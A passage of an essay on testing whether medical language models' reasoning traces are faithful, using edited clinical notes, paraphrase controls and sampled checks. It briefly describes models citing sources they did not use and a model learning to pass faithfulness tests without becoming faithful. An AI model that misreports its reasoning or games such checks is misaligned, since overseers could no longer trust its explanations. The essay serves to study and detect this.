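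Each version of the note, including the unchanged one, needs repeated runs. An edit clearly matters if the onset changes in 18 of 20 runs with it and 1 of 20 without it, but not if the counts are 4 and 3. Altered reasoning traces also need a control. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a test of medical models that read images, a second model changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, and a separate paraphrase changes none. If the paraphrase alone changes the answer, the altered fact isn't the cause.

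That recipe's filter for trivial edits would fail on extraction. It rejects an altered trace if its word overlap with the original exceeds 0.75, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The trace above has 12 different words. Changing "two" to "five" leaves 11 shared words out of 13, an overlap of 0.85, so the filter would reject the edit that matters. A program that checks that only the number has changed would be better.

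Real notes often mention the onset more than once, so an edit has to cover every mention. If the history has "two days ago" and the assessment has "2-day history of chest pain", editing only one makes the note contradict itself, and either answer is defensible.

A team doesn't have to run all these tests on every note, which would take a lot of compute. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) checks on every record whether the cited values are real, which takes little compute, and reruns the model with some data hidden only on a random sample. If 100 sampled notes show no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which is probably low enough for most research databases. The OPQRST prompt would be a good one to start with because its reasoning steps haven't been tested.

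### Training that rewards only the entities

ReasoningNER would also be worth testing, because its reinforcement learning rewards only the entities and their format. That reward could make the traces more faithful only where better reasoning leads to better entities, and the traces added little to ReasoningNER's F1.

The earlier fine-tuning stage has a different problem, because it trained the small model to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's traces, selected by a filter that favoured plausible reasoning. At best, these traces describe how R1, a much larger model, reached its answers. The small model may find the entities differently while writing in R1's style.

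Evidence from outside medicine fits this expectation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents, trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers, with the models they started from. It measures how often each cites a source it didn't really use. Across four datasets, 11 of the 12 differences were small enough to be due to chance, and in the twelfth the trained agent was three points worse. Rewarding correct answers apparently didn't make such citations less common, or much more common.

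A developer could reward a model for quoting text that exists in the note, which is easy to check, but that would make its traces grounded and not necessarily faithful. Rewarding the model for changing both its trace and its answer when the note changes would come closer to faithfulness. The model might learn to pass that test without becoming faithful, so the developer would have to hold out some kinds of edits for the final check.
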